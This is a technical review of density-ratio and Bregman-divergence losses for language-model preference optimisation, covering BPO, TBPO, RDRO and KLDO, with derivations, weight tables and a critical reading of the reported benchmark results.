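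The two are equal under RLHF's best policy. In the example with $\beta = 1$, that policy has ratios of 1.69 for "Canberra" and 0.23 for "Sydney", and dividing the second by the first gives the same 0.135.

Higuchi and Suzuki estimate a ratio for a single response, while BPO uses a ratio for a pair of responses. Kim and colleagues argue that unpaired data can't include a preference between two particular responses, which may make the training signal less precise.

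BPO's guarantee still depends on the Bradley-Terry model. In the cycle of two-to-one preferences that no scores can fit, each outcome ratio is 1/2, and the three multiply to 1/8. Any policy's estimates of the three ratios always multiply to 1, so no policy can match the data.

### From the divergence to a usable loss

Kim and colleagues average the Bregman error over labelled pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(R_{\text{data}}) - h(R) - h'(R)(R_{\text{data}} - R)\big].$$

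The awkward part is $h'(R)\,R_{\text{data}}$, because nobody knows $R_{\text{data}}$ for a given pair. Multiplying $R_{\text{data}}$ by the probability of the observed label gives the probability of the opposite label, so the average of this term equals the average of $h'(R)$ over pairs with the labels reversed. Those pairs are already in the data. Swapping the names of the two responses turns a reversed pair into an ordinary one and $R$ into $1/R$. The loss for one pair is therefore

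$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R).$$

With half the logistic estimator's convex function, $h(R) = \tfrac12[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)]$, the first two terms sum to $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$, and the last term is also $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$. The total is $\log(1+R)$, which is the DPO loss.

The derivative with respect to $\log R$ is

$$W(R) = R^2 h''(R) + \frac{h''(1/R)}{R}.$$

Since $\log R = \beta(\log r_l - \log r_w)$, the gradient is

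$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\beta\, W(R)\big[\nabla_\theta \log r_w - \nabla_\theta \log r_l\big].$$

The bracketed term is the same as in DPO's gradient, so for any $h$ the loss pushes the two log-likelihoods with equal and opposite weight. The choice of $h$ changes only $W$, which determines how much each pair counts.

KLIEP and LSIF both have a version for pairs. So does Basu's power divergence, the family with a parameter $\lambda$ that Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori had used to connect them. Kim and colleagues found that its gradients grow with $\lambda$, so they divided it by $s(\lambda+1)$ and called the result scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA):

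$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SBA}} = \frac{R^{\lambda+1}}{s(\lambda+1)} - \frac{R^{-\lambda}}{s\lambda}, \qquad W = \frac{R^{\lambda+1} + R^{-\lambda}}{s}.$$

Setting $s = 4$ makes the weight at the start of training equal to DPO's. The table gives the weights with $\beta = 1$ for a pair the policy ranks wrongly ($R = 10$), a pair at the start of training ($R = 1$) and a pair the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin ($R = 0.1$).

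| Loss | Loss for one pair | Weight on both responses | $R = 10$ | $R = 1$ | $R = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+R)$ | $R/(1+R)$ | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| KLIEP | $R + \log R$ | $R + 1$ | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |
| LSIF | $R^2 - 2/R$ | $2R^2 + 2/R$ | 200 | 4 | 20 |
| SBA, $\lambda = -0.5$ | $\sqrt R$ | $\sqrt R/2$ | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| SBA, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $R^{1.5}/6 - R^{-0.5}/2$ | $(R^{1.5} + R^{-0.5})/4$ | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

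Once the margin is wide, DPO almost stops training on a pair, while SBA with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.80.

The estimator's rule about unequal weights still holds, but it applies to the two possible labels on a pair. In every row, the weight at $R = 10$ is ten times the weight at $R = 0.1$. If the policy predicts that "Canberra" will win ten times as often as "Sydney", a label that goes the other way gets ten times the weight of one that agrees. Under KLIEP, for example, with $R$ at the correct 0.135, the 88.1% of labels that favour "Canberra" get a weight of 1.135 each and the 11.9% that favour "Sydney" get 8.39. Share times weight is 1.00 for both labels, so the estimate doesn't change. The chosen and rejected responses within a pair can still have the same weight.

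### What equal weights imply for displacement

"Rejected down" and "both down" have the same $R$, so every loss in the table has the same value and weights for both. For a single pair, the choice of $h$ can't change whether a small step lowers the chosen response's likelihood. In the second row of the entanglement table, that likelihood decreases with all of these losses, and $h$ only affects how much.

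The choice could matter over a batch, because it changes which pairs dominate the update. A positive $\lambda$ puts more weight on pairs with a wide margin. The rejected response in many of those pairs is probably already very unlikely, so SBA could make displacement worse through squeezing.

The May 2025 version of the BPO paper doesn't settle this. Its appendix plots gradient norms and its main text shows reward margins spreading out as $\lambda$ rises, but neither plots the chosen and rejected likelihoods separately. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the under-specification of such losses "likelihood underdetermination", and BPO does nothing to correct it.

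A second problem is that when $\lambda$ is zero or positive, the loss goes to minus infinity as $R$ approaches zero. Opposite labels on the same pair would prevent this, but most preference datasets label each pair once. The policy can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by widening the margin, much like the train-loss hacking that Kato and Teshima described in density-ratio estimation.

Kim and colleagues found that gradients became very large when $R$ was too small, so in the dialogue experiments they clipped it at a minimum of 0.01. An ordinary clip removes the gradient when $R$ is below the limit. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the setting that gave their best dialogue result, a pair's weight would fall from about 63 just above the limit to zero just below it. The unscaled version failed to train when $\lambda$ was 1.2 or higher.

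Unequal weights can enter BPO by another route, through the formula for $R$. Kim and colleagues also tried the ratio from f-DPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with another divergence. With the forward KL divergence and $\beta = 1$, the ratio is

$$R = \exp\left(\frac{1}{r_w} - \frac{1}{r_l}\right),$$

and the weights are $W(R)/r_w$ for the chosen response and $W(R)/r_l$ for the rejected one. In "rejected down", the rejected response therefore gets ten times the weight of the chosen one, whereas DIL's losses favour the chosen response. This version did badly on dialogue. It won 34.5% of comparisons with the logistic function and 39.5% with SBA, against 48.5% for ordinary DPO.

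### Win rates and diversity

The main dialogue experiments used Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the dataset's chosen responses and with the output of the original fine-tuned model. Higher entropy means that the model spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens, which makes its output more varied. The table includes the f-DPO version with the highest win rate and the best version of f-PO, which matches the policy to RLHF's best policy using other divergences.

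| Method | Against chosen | Against fine-tuned model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| f-DPO, $\chi^2$ | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.531 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.901 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.908 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.010 |

The f-DPO and f-PO versions beat DPO on win rate but gave less varied responses, while SBA improved both win rate and variety. All the BPO versions have the same optimal policy as DPO, so any real difference must come from limited data, an imperfect model or incomplete training. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why the choice of $h$ matters.

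The 8.5-point lead is uncertain because the test used only 100 prompts, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped. With 100 independent judgements, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and judging the same pair again adds less information than judging a new prompt. The 57.0% is also the highest of eight scores for different values of $\lambda$, though Kim and colleagues selected f-DPO's setting by win rate too.

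The comparison of the scaled and unscaled losses suggests that the scores may be noisy. For a given $\lambda$, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, which RMSProp, the optimiser used in the experiments, largely cancels by dividing each gradient by its recent typical size. Yet the win rates were 53.5% and 48.5% at $\lambda = 0$, and 56.5% and 50.5% at $\lambda = 1$. Either some numerical detail of training matters a lot, or gaps of five or six points can arise by chance.

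The other tasks used $\lambda = -0.5$, which makes the loss $\sqrt R$. Its weight shrinks as the margin grows, like DPO's, so these results don't support the idea of putting more weight on confident pairs. On dialogue, this setting did no better than DPO (48.0% against 48.5%). On TL;DR summaries with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it won 61.0% of comparisons against the chosen summaries, while DPO won 47.0%. The summarisation runs also used a larger $\beta$ (0.5 instead of 0.1), which may have made the shape of the loss matter more, but the paper doesn't explain why the results on the two tasks differ.

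The main result is on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. After a correction for length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 55.9% of comparisons when trained with BPO and 53.7% when trained with SimPO. Without the correction, the win rates were 51.5% for BPO, with a reported standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 47.5% for SimPO. BPO used SimPO's ratio here, which has per-token average log-likelihoods and no reference model, so the gain is over SimPO's logistic loss. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, BPO scored 38.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35.5% to 39.7% that includes SimPO's score of 36.5%. Kim and colleagues took the SimPO scores from the original SimPO paper.

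A comparison on Mistral 7B is more informative about BPO's effect on ordinary DPO. Switching to BPO's loss raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 19.1% with DPO's ratio, and from 21.5% to 23.7% with SimPO's. The direction of the effect is consistent across these models, and BPO is easy to try because only the loss formula changes.

### One ratio for each token position

A year later, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, moved the ratio from whole responses to individual tokens. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), compares the two responses position by position. Write $r_{w,t}$ for the policy ratio of the chosen response's token number $t$, given the tokens before it, and $r_{l,t}$ for the same quantity in the rejected response. The estimate at position $t$ is

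$$R_t = \left(w_t\,\frac{r_{l,t}}{r_{w,t}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The extra factor $w_t$ is needed because the two tokens follow different text. In DPO, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Once the responses diverge, each prefix has its own constant, and $w_t$ is the constant for the rejected prefix divided by the one for the chosen prefix. If the chosen prefix is already in a better position, $w_t$ is below 1, so the whole difference is not attributed to the next token.

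Nobody can compute these constants exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues offer two approximations. TBPO-Q trains a small network to predict them from the language model's last hidden layer, and that training does not change the language model. TBPO-A scores each token by how much better it is than the average continuation, which replaces the constants with KL divergences between the reference model and the policy.

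The loss averages BPO's loss over token positions, up to the length of the shorter response. If the chosen solution to a maths problem has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the last 100 tokens of the chosen solution have no term of their own in this average, even if they contain the answer.

The experiments used SBA with $\lambda = 0$, $s = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If we treat $w_t$ as a constant, the two tokens at a position share a weight of $(1+R_t)/4$, apart from common factors, so the loss again pushes them equally in opposite directions. The weight also changes little. For example, if $w_t$ is 1 and the rejected token's policy ratio is a tenth of the chosen token's, $R_t$ is $0.1^{0.1} = 0.79$ and the weight is 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start. The weight cannot fall below 0.25, so TBPO keeps pushing at each position, whereas DPO reduces the weight on every token in a pair once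 the total margin is wide.

This leaves the shared-token problem largely unchanged, because the loss still raises a shared word's probability in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one. The paper reports no likelihood curves for chosen responses.

The theory also has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the preference probabilities at each step to get token-level preferences from a label on the whole response. If two steps each favour the chosen response with probability 0.8, the product is 0.64 for the chosen response and 0.04 for the rejected one. The remaining 32% of cases have no winner, though a labeller always picks one. Their proof that TBPO recovers the best token-level policy relies on this model. They describe the method as a surrogate derived from response-level preferences, which seems accurate.

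They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. TDPO and TIS-DPO are earlier token-level versions of DPO.

| Method | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, average | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 18.5 | 55.6 | 68.7 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 34.9 | 59.3 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 28.7 | 58.4 | 75.1 | 67.9 |
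| TIS-DPO | 34.4 | 59.7 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| BPO | 32.9 | 58.3 | 73.2 | 65.7 |
| TBPO-Q | 39.3 | 61.0 | 78.9 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 39.0 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

TBPO had the highest average with both models, and its leads of four or five points on GSM8K are well above the reported standard errors of about 1.2. With $w_t$ fixed at 1, which removes the correction for different prefixes, the Llama average was 68.4, so about half of the gain over DPO remained. The ablations don't include a logistic loss with the same token-level ratio, so it's unclear from the results whether the Bregman function helped.

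BPO itself averaged below DPO on both models. This is the only independent test of BPO covered here, but it isn't an exact replication. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their own implementation because, they say, the original code was unavailable, although the NeurIPS abstract by Kim and colleagues links to a project page on GitHub. They also used benchmarks with fixed answers, whereas the original gains were in win rates.

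On 200 held-out prompts from Anthropic-HH, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A beat the dataset's chosen responses 96.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for DPO. The fine-tuned model already beat them 86.5% of the time, so the chosen responses were easy to beat. TBPO's answers were also shorter than those of the other methods, so a bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain its lead. On four H100 processors, training took 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A, 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q and 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO.

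## Bounding the ratio to stop unstable training, April 2026

The weight DDRO gives a rejected response grows without limit as the policy's probability for that response nears twice the reference model's, and the smoothing that prevents this changes what the policy learns. In April 2026, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues at NTT proposed relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO) in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. Like DDRO, RDRO assumes that the reference model's output is a mixture of good and bad responses, but it estimates a different ratio, which has a fixed upper limit.

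### From the mixture to the loss

Write $\alpha$ for the share of good responses in the mixture, which was $t$ in DDRO. RDRO estimates the relative density ratio of Yamada and colleagues, with good responses in the numerator:

$$r^* = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{\alpha\, p_{\text{good}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{bad}}} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The second equality uses the mixture assumption. Since the policy is supposed to become $p_{\text{good}}$, RDRO uses the policy ratio $r$ as its estimate of $r^*$. RDRO's loss is always defined because $r$ is positive for every policy, whereas DDRO's estimate turns negative when $r$ exceeds $1/\alpha$.

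DDRO's weight on rejected responses spikes when its estimate of the ratio $p_{\text{bad}}/p_{\text{good}}$ is close to zero. Takahashi and colleagues instead attribute DDRO's instability to the ratio becoming infinite for a response that appears only among the bad ones, but with equal shares, neither of DDRO's weights exceeds 1 when the estimate is large. RDRO still removes the spikes because its loss has no singularity at zero.

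The loss is again the logistic one, with samples from the reference model in the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+r)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log(1+1/r)\big].$$

The data contain no reference samples, but the mixture assumption supplies a substitute. A fraction $\alpha$ of the first average comes from good responses and the rest from bad ones. Since $\log(1+1/r) = \log(1+r) - \log r$, the loss for one chosen and one rejected response is

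$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDRO}} = (1+\alpha)\log(1+r_w) - \log r_w + (1-\alpha)\log(1+r_l).$$

Existing estimators of the relative ratio used least squares. Takahashi and colleagues chose the logistic function because it worked better in practice.

### Where the pushes stop

Let $T = \log r$. The derivative of $\log(1+r)$ with respect to $T$ is $\sigma(T)$, so the loss multiplies the gradients of the two log-likelihoods by

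$$c_w = (1+\alpha)\,\sigma(T_w) - 1, \qquad c_l = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(T_l).$$

A negative coefficient raises the response's likelihood and a positive one lowers it. The chosen coefficient is close to −1 when $r_w$ is tiny and reaches zero at $r_w = 1/\alpha$, where $\sigma(T_w) = 1/(1+\alpha)$. For larger $r_w$ it is positive, so the loss lowers the chosen response's likelihood. The rejected coefficient is never negative and stays below $1-\alpha$, and no response can have a weight above 1.

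With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chosen push stops when the response's probability has doubled. The weights at the three states are as follows.

| State | Loss | Weight, chosen | Weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| rejected down | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| both down | 2.45 | 0.86 | 0.005 |

A chosen response that has fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability gets a weight of almost 1, whereas DDRO's smoothed loss gives it 0.0005. This high weight depends on the logistic function. Least squares would give the two responses in "both down" weights of 0.095 and 0.00005, and would do little to raise the chosen one's probability again.

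At the start of training, the chosen and rejected responses both have weight $(1-\alpha)/2$, for any $\alpha$. As with BCO and NCA, the first update for a single pair therefore has the same direction as DPO's and can lower the chosen response's likelihood.

RDRO needs no smoothing, so its minimum stays at $p_{\text{good}}$ when the mixture assumption holds. In the Australian example, "Sydney" has a correct ratio of 0.573. It makes up 22.9% of the good responses, where each upward push has a weight of 0.454, and 57.1% of the bad ones, where each downward push has a weight of 0.182. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.104 in both cases, so the pushes balance. The policy learns to answer "Canberra" 67.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% under the smoothed DDRO loss.

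Takahashi and colleagues point out that DDRO's smoothing function and RDRO's loss both contain the softplus function, $\log(1+e^T)$, and say that the stabilising transformation arises naturally in their derivation. But the two losses apply softplus to different quantities and have different weights and minima.

### The same loss as NCA

For a pair with $\alpha = 0.5$, RDRO's loss is identical to the paired NCA loss from 2024 with $\beta = 1$. NCA's terms expand as

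$$-\log\sigma(\log r) = \log(1+r) - \log r, \qquad -\log\sigma(-\log r) = \log(1+r).$$

NCA has one term of the first kind for the chosen response and half a term of the second kind for each response. They add up to

$$\tfrac32\log(1+r_w) - \log r_w + \tfrac12\log(1+r_l),$$

which is RDRO's loss without even a constant left over.

The identity extends to more than two responses. If a prompt has $K$ responses and only the best one counts as good, NCA gives each response a downward term with coefficient $1/K$. RDRO with $\alpha = 1/K$ has the same terms. With UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, the upward push on the chosen response would stop when its ratio reached 4.

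The derivations interpret the loss differently. Chen and colleagues start from rewards and target the best policy for the RLHF objective. For preference pairs, they let the strength of the KL penalty go to zero, which would make the target a policy that always gives the highest-reward response. On pairs sampled from the reference model, the policy instead settles at the distribution of chosen responses, as RDRO's derivation correctly describes. In the "Canberra" example, that puts the answer's probability at 67.5%.

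The identity doesn't make NCA's published results evidence for RDRO. Chen and colleagues' reasoning experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which moves the stopping point from a ratio of 2 to 1,024, and RDRO has no $\beta$. Takahashi and colleagues instead treat $\alpha$ as the regularisation parameter, since a large $\alpha$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. They also drop the KL penalty in DDRO's objective.

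In a grid search over settings, Chen and colleagues found that DPO sometimes collapsed, or failed to improve the model once the policy had moved far from the reference. NCA had neither problem and tolerated larger departures. This suggests that the form of the loss helps stability even when its ceiling is far away.

### Bounded weights and gradient clipping

Most training runs already guard against spikes with gradient clipping. If the length of the whole batch's gradient exceeds a limit, clipping scales the gradient down to that limit. Takahashi and colleagues used a limit of 1 for every method they tested.

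Clipping limits the size of a step but doesn't change its direction. Suppose a batch has 128 responses, and one of them has a weight of 199, as a rejected response does under unsmoothed DDRO when $r_l = 1.99$. The other 127 have a weight of 1. If all the log-likelihood gradients have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the gradients of the 127 ordinary responses add up to a vector of length about 11, while the outlier's weighted gradient has length 199. The clipped step therefore still points almost exactly along the outlier's gradient, and the other 127 responses have little effect on it.

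RDRO with $\alpha = 0.5$ would give that rejected response a weight of 0.33. The limit applies to each response before the gradients are added, so the other responses keep their influence. However, it limits only the weight. A response whose log-likelihood has an unusually large gradient can still dominate a batch, so clipping remains useful.

### What happened during training

Takahashi and colleagues plotted the training of Llama 3 8B on UF-G, the GPT-3.5 responses from UltraFeedback. Under DDRO, the log-ratios of both good and bad responses moved far from zero. Under RDRO, they moved less, while the gap between them kept growing. RDRO's gradients were sometimes larger than those of KTO or smoothed DDRO, but they did not explode as the original DDRO's did.

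The weights plausibly explain both patterns. The run used $\alpha = 0.39$, so RDRO's weight on a good response falls to zero at a ratio of 2.56, or a log-ratio of 0.94. Smoothed DDRO has no such cutoff, and its weight on a good response rises as the response becomes more likely. When a good response becomes less likely, RDRO's weight on it rises towards 1, while the weights in KTO and smoothed DDRO shrink towards zero. That would make RDRO's gradients larger.

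By the usual measure, RDRO looks less stable than competing methods. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stable training should instead mean avoiding exploding gradients and keeping the policy from moving too far from the reference model. They cite earlier work in which large moves away from the reference model made models worse.

The first half of this definition is uncontroversial, but the second is closer to a claim about what makes a good policy. A model that learned nothing would satisfy both halves perfectly. RDRO could in principle prevent likelihood displacement, but the paper claims only that the two groups of responses separated without moving too far, not that good responses became more likely.

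### A tighter error bound

RDRO's consistency theorem bounds the same squared error as DDRO's:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[(\hat\pi - p_{\text{good}})^2\big]\Big] \le \frac{2}{\alpha\mu}\Big[\inf_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) + 4\Big(L_1 + \frac{L_2}{\alpha}\Big)\big(\alpha R_N + (1-\alpha)R_M\big)\Big].$$

Both bounds shrink at the same rate as the data grow, but Takahashi and colleagues' bound replaces $G$, the largest true ratio of bad to good, with the ceiling $1/\alpha$. It also drops the factor $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the smallest probability of any good response. That factor alone could be $10^{301}$ for a 500-token response, so they call their guarantee significantly tighter.

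Most of the difference comes from a loose step in Higuchi and Suzuki's proof, though, and not from DDRO itself. Write $\hat g$ for DDRO's estimated ratio and $g^*$ for the true one. The errors in the probability and in the ratio are related by

$$|\pi_\theta - p_{\text{good}}| = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_\theta\,\frac{p_{\text{good}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\hat g - g^*|.$$

The mixture assumption implies that $p_{\text{good}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $1/\alpha$, and $\pi_\theta$ is at most 1, so the error in the probability is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the error in the ratio. This factor does not depend on $m$. Higuchi and Suzuki instead bounded $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from below by $\alpha m$ and the other two probabilities from above by 1, which introduces $1/m^2$. With the sharper step, the factor in front of DDRO's bound is $2/\mu$ when $\alpha = 0.5$, while RDRO's is $4/\mu$.

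RDRO still has the advantage of a larger $\mu$, the smallest second derivative of the convex function over the possible ratios. For the logistic function, the second derivative is 1/6 at a ratio of 2, RDRO's maximum, but about a millionth at a bad-to-good ratio of 1,000.

Takahashi and colleagues' bound requires a single positive $\mu$ that holds for all ratios, and the logistic function has none. As with DDRO's theorem, the bound therefore covers the loss they used only if every policy the model can express keeps its ratios within fixed positive limits. The ceiling of $1/\alpha$ doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to the true ratio, and the ratio of a policy in training can exceed it. Training runs also produce ratios as small as $10^{-20}$.

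### AlpacaEval results

The main experiments compared RDRO with KTO and smoothed DDRO on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The UF-G dataset has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with one response per prompt. The MIX-14K dataset has 6,750 good and 6,750 bad responses from three sources, with one of each per prompt. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128, which took roughly 105 to 125 updates. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent and averaged over three runs. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses and also generated the ones they were compared against.

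| Model | UF-G: KTO | DDRO | RDRO | MIX-14K: KTO | DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average with every model, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant for the two Llama models. Its largest lead over DDRO was 1.6 points, on Llama 8B, where the standard deviations across runs were at most 0.3 points. These deviations reflect only randomness in training, since every run used the same test prompts.

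RDRO and DDRO tied on MIX-14K. Takahashi and colleagues think this dataset is easier because it has both a good and a bad response to every prompt, which leaves less room for the methods to differ. They consider UF-G more realistic because ordinary user feedback rarely covers both.

All three methods discard the pairings in MIX-14K, which DPO could use. Losing them may not hurt performance much. Higuchi and Suzuki broke up the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback to train DDRO, and DDRO still beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points with all four of their models. Those models were older and had no instruction tuning, so the result may not carry over to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

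The two groups got different results for KTO. In Higuchi and Suzuki's tests on UF-G, KTO won 66% to 74% of AlpacaEval comparisons, depending on the model, and DDRO won 53% to 60%. (DDRO did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.) Higuchi and Suzuki used a different judge from Takahashi and colleagues, and they trained KTO with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, taken from the KTO paper. Takahashi and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every method, the rate Higuchi and Suzuki had used for DDRO.

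A low learning rate may have limited KTO's performance, but too little training doesn't explain its scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Model | UF-G: KTO | DDRO | RDRO | MIX-14K: KTO | DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 25.2 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 55.3 |
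| Llama 8B | 19.0 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 66.8 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

Llama 8B scored only 19.0% after KTO on UF-G, compared with 61% to 70% in every other combination. A model that had barely changed should not have lost that much, so KTO seems to have changed it substantially for the worse. DDRO's score of 61.5% suggests similar but milder damage.

Some of this damage may be to answer format rather than reasoning. Qwen 3B scores close to zero after training with every method, while the smaller Qwen 1.5B scores above 24%, which would be strange if the benchmark measured only reasoning. Qwen 3B also scored poorly before training, and Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't suit that model. Even so, Llama 8B's results on UF-G are the best evidence that limiting departures from the reference model protects existing abilities.

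### One share for every prompt

Like DDRO, RDRO assumes that the share of good responses is the same for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the fraction of good examples in the dataset, which was 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K. That fraction can be far from the reference model's actual success rate on a given prompt, and the ceiling makes this mismatch harmful.

Suppose the reference model answers a maths question correctly 10% of the time, and the data contain one correct and one wrong solution. The good responses are all correct, so the right policy would always be correct, with a ratio of 10. But $\alpha = 0.5$ sets the ceiling at 2. The loss stops raising the probability of correct answers at that ratio and lowers it beyond that, while it continues to lower the probability of wrong answers. With unlimited data, the policy settles at a ratio of about 2.55 and is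 correct about 26% of the time. DDRO's unsmoothed loss and supervised fine-tuning would both bring it to 100%, as would RDRO with $\alpha = 0.1$, the true share of correct answers.

The ceiling is also low for long responses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, RDRO stops increasing the probability of a 500-token response once each token has become 0.14% more likely on average. Many of the good responses in UF-G and MIX-14K come from models other than the one being trained, so their true ratios may be far above the ceiling. On such data, the ceiling mainly limits how far training moves the policy, even though it comes from the mixture assumption.

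A smaller complication is that the paper's sample code can lead to unequal weighting of the two classes. The published loss averages the good and bad responses separately, so they count equally even when there are more of one kind. The sample code returns the losses for both classes in a single list. If the training program takes a plain average of that list, the good responses in UF-G get 39% of the total weight instead of half. For a response that is equally common in both classes, the pushes would then balance at a ratio of 0.74 instead of the correct value of 1. This makes no difference with balanced data such as MIX-14K.

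Takahashi and colleagues retrained all four models with a range of values of $\alpha$ to see how much the share matters. The AlpacaEval scores on UF-G varied only slightly. On MIX-14K, most values gave no significant difference from DDRO. They conclude that the method is robust and recommend the dataset's fraction of good examples as the default.

The test is reassuring for anyone who has to choose $\alpha$, but it provides less evidence about the assumption. At the start of training, both weights share a factor that falls from 0.35 at $\alpha = 0.3$ to 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.7$. AdamW, like RMSProp, largely cancels such a factor. With little more than a hundred updates at a low learning rate, many responses may never get near the ceiling, where the choice of $\alpha$ matters most. Every run also applied one value to all prompts. A test of the assumption would compare that with a separate share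 for each prompt, as NFT uses for maths questions.

The loss could also avoid using the share, which enters the derivation only when labelled responses replace samples from the reference model. If the reference model generated new samples instead, the loss would need only those and the good examples, and its minimum would be $p_{\text{good}}$ for any success rate. Generalised self-imitation learning, the 2024 forerunner of DIL, works this way in its simplest form. This approach requires extra generation and discards any information in the bad labels.

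## Ratio losses for safety data and for ranked responses, 2025 and 2026

DIL, DDRO and RDRO use their losses to estimate a ratio, but these losses also measure how far apart two distributions are. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this second property to explain safety training in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They call the two distributions aligned and unaligned. For a harmful request, refusals are aligned and compliant answers are unaligned. In 2026, researchers applied similar ideas to pairs with separate safety labels and to ranked lists.

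### The lowest loss is a divergence

Let $p$ be the aligned distribution, $q$ the unaligned one and $\rho = p/q$. Putting the true ratio into the general Bregman loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[f'(\rho)\rho - f(\rho)\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\big[f'(\rho)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[f(\rho)\big],$$

because $\mathbb{E}_q[\rho f'(\rho)] = \mathbb{E}_p[f'(\rho)]$. If $f(1) = 0$, then $\mathbb{E}_q[f(\rho)]$ is called an f-divergence, a measure of distance that is zero when the two distributions agree. A ratio estimator's lowest possible loss is therefore minus a divergence, up to a constant.

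Haldar and colleagues show that BCO estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence and KTO estimates the total variation distance. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It depends only on which responses have a ratio above 1, so KTO doesn't estimate the ratio. In the Australian example, only "Canberra" is more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones, and KTO's best policy would produce it every time. DPO's minimum matches no known divergence, though total variation gives a bound on it.

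In a simulation with two normal distributions, the divergence that DPO estimates levelled off sooner than the others as the distributions moved apart. Haldar and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO will separate safe from harmful text less well. The inference is weak, because the divergence is between two sets of data and training the policy doesn't change it. By their theorem, BCO and the new loss they propose have the same best policy, even though the two losses estimate different divergences. Any difference in their results therefore has to come from training, where the gradient weights matter.

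### A logarithm around the rejected average

The new loss, called KLDO (KL-divergence optimiser), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLDO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\big[\beta \log r\big] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[r^\beta\big].$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the KLIEP loss with a logarithm around the rejected average. For a batch with $n$ rejected responses, the second term is $\log\big(\tfrac1n\sum_j r_j^\beta\big)$. Its derivative with respect to $\log r_i$ is

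$$\beta\,\frac{r_i^\beta}{\sum_j r_j^\beta}.$$

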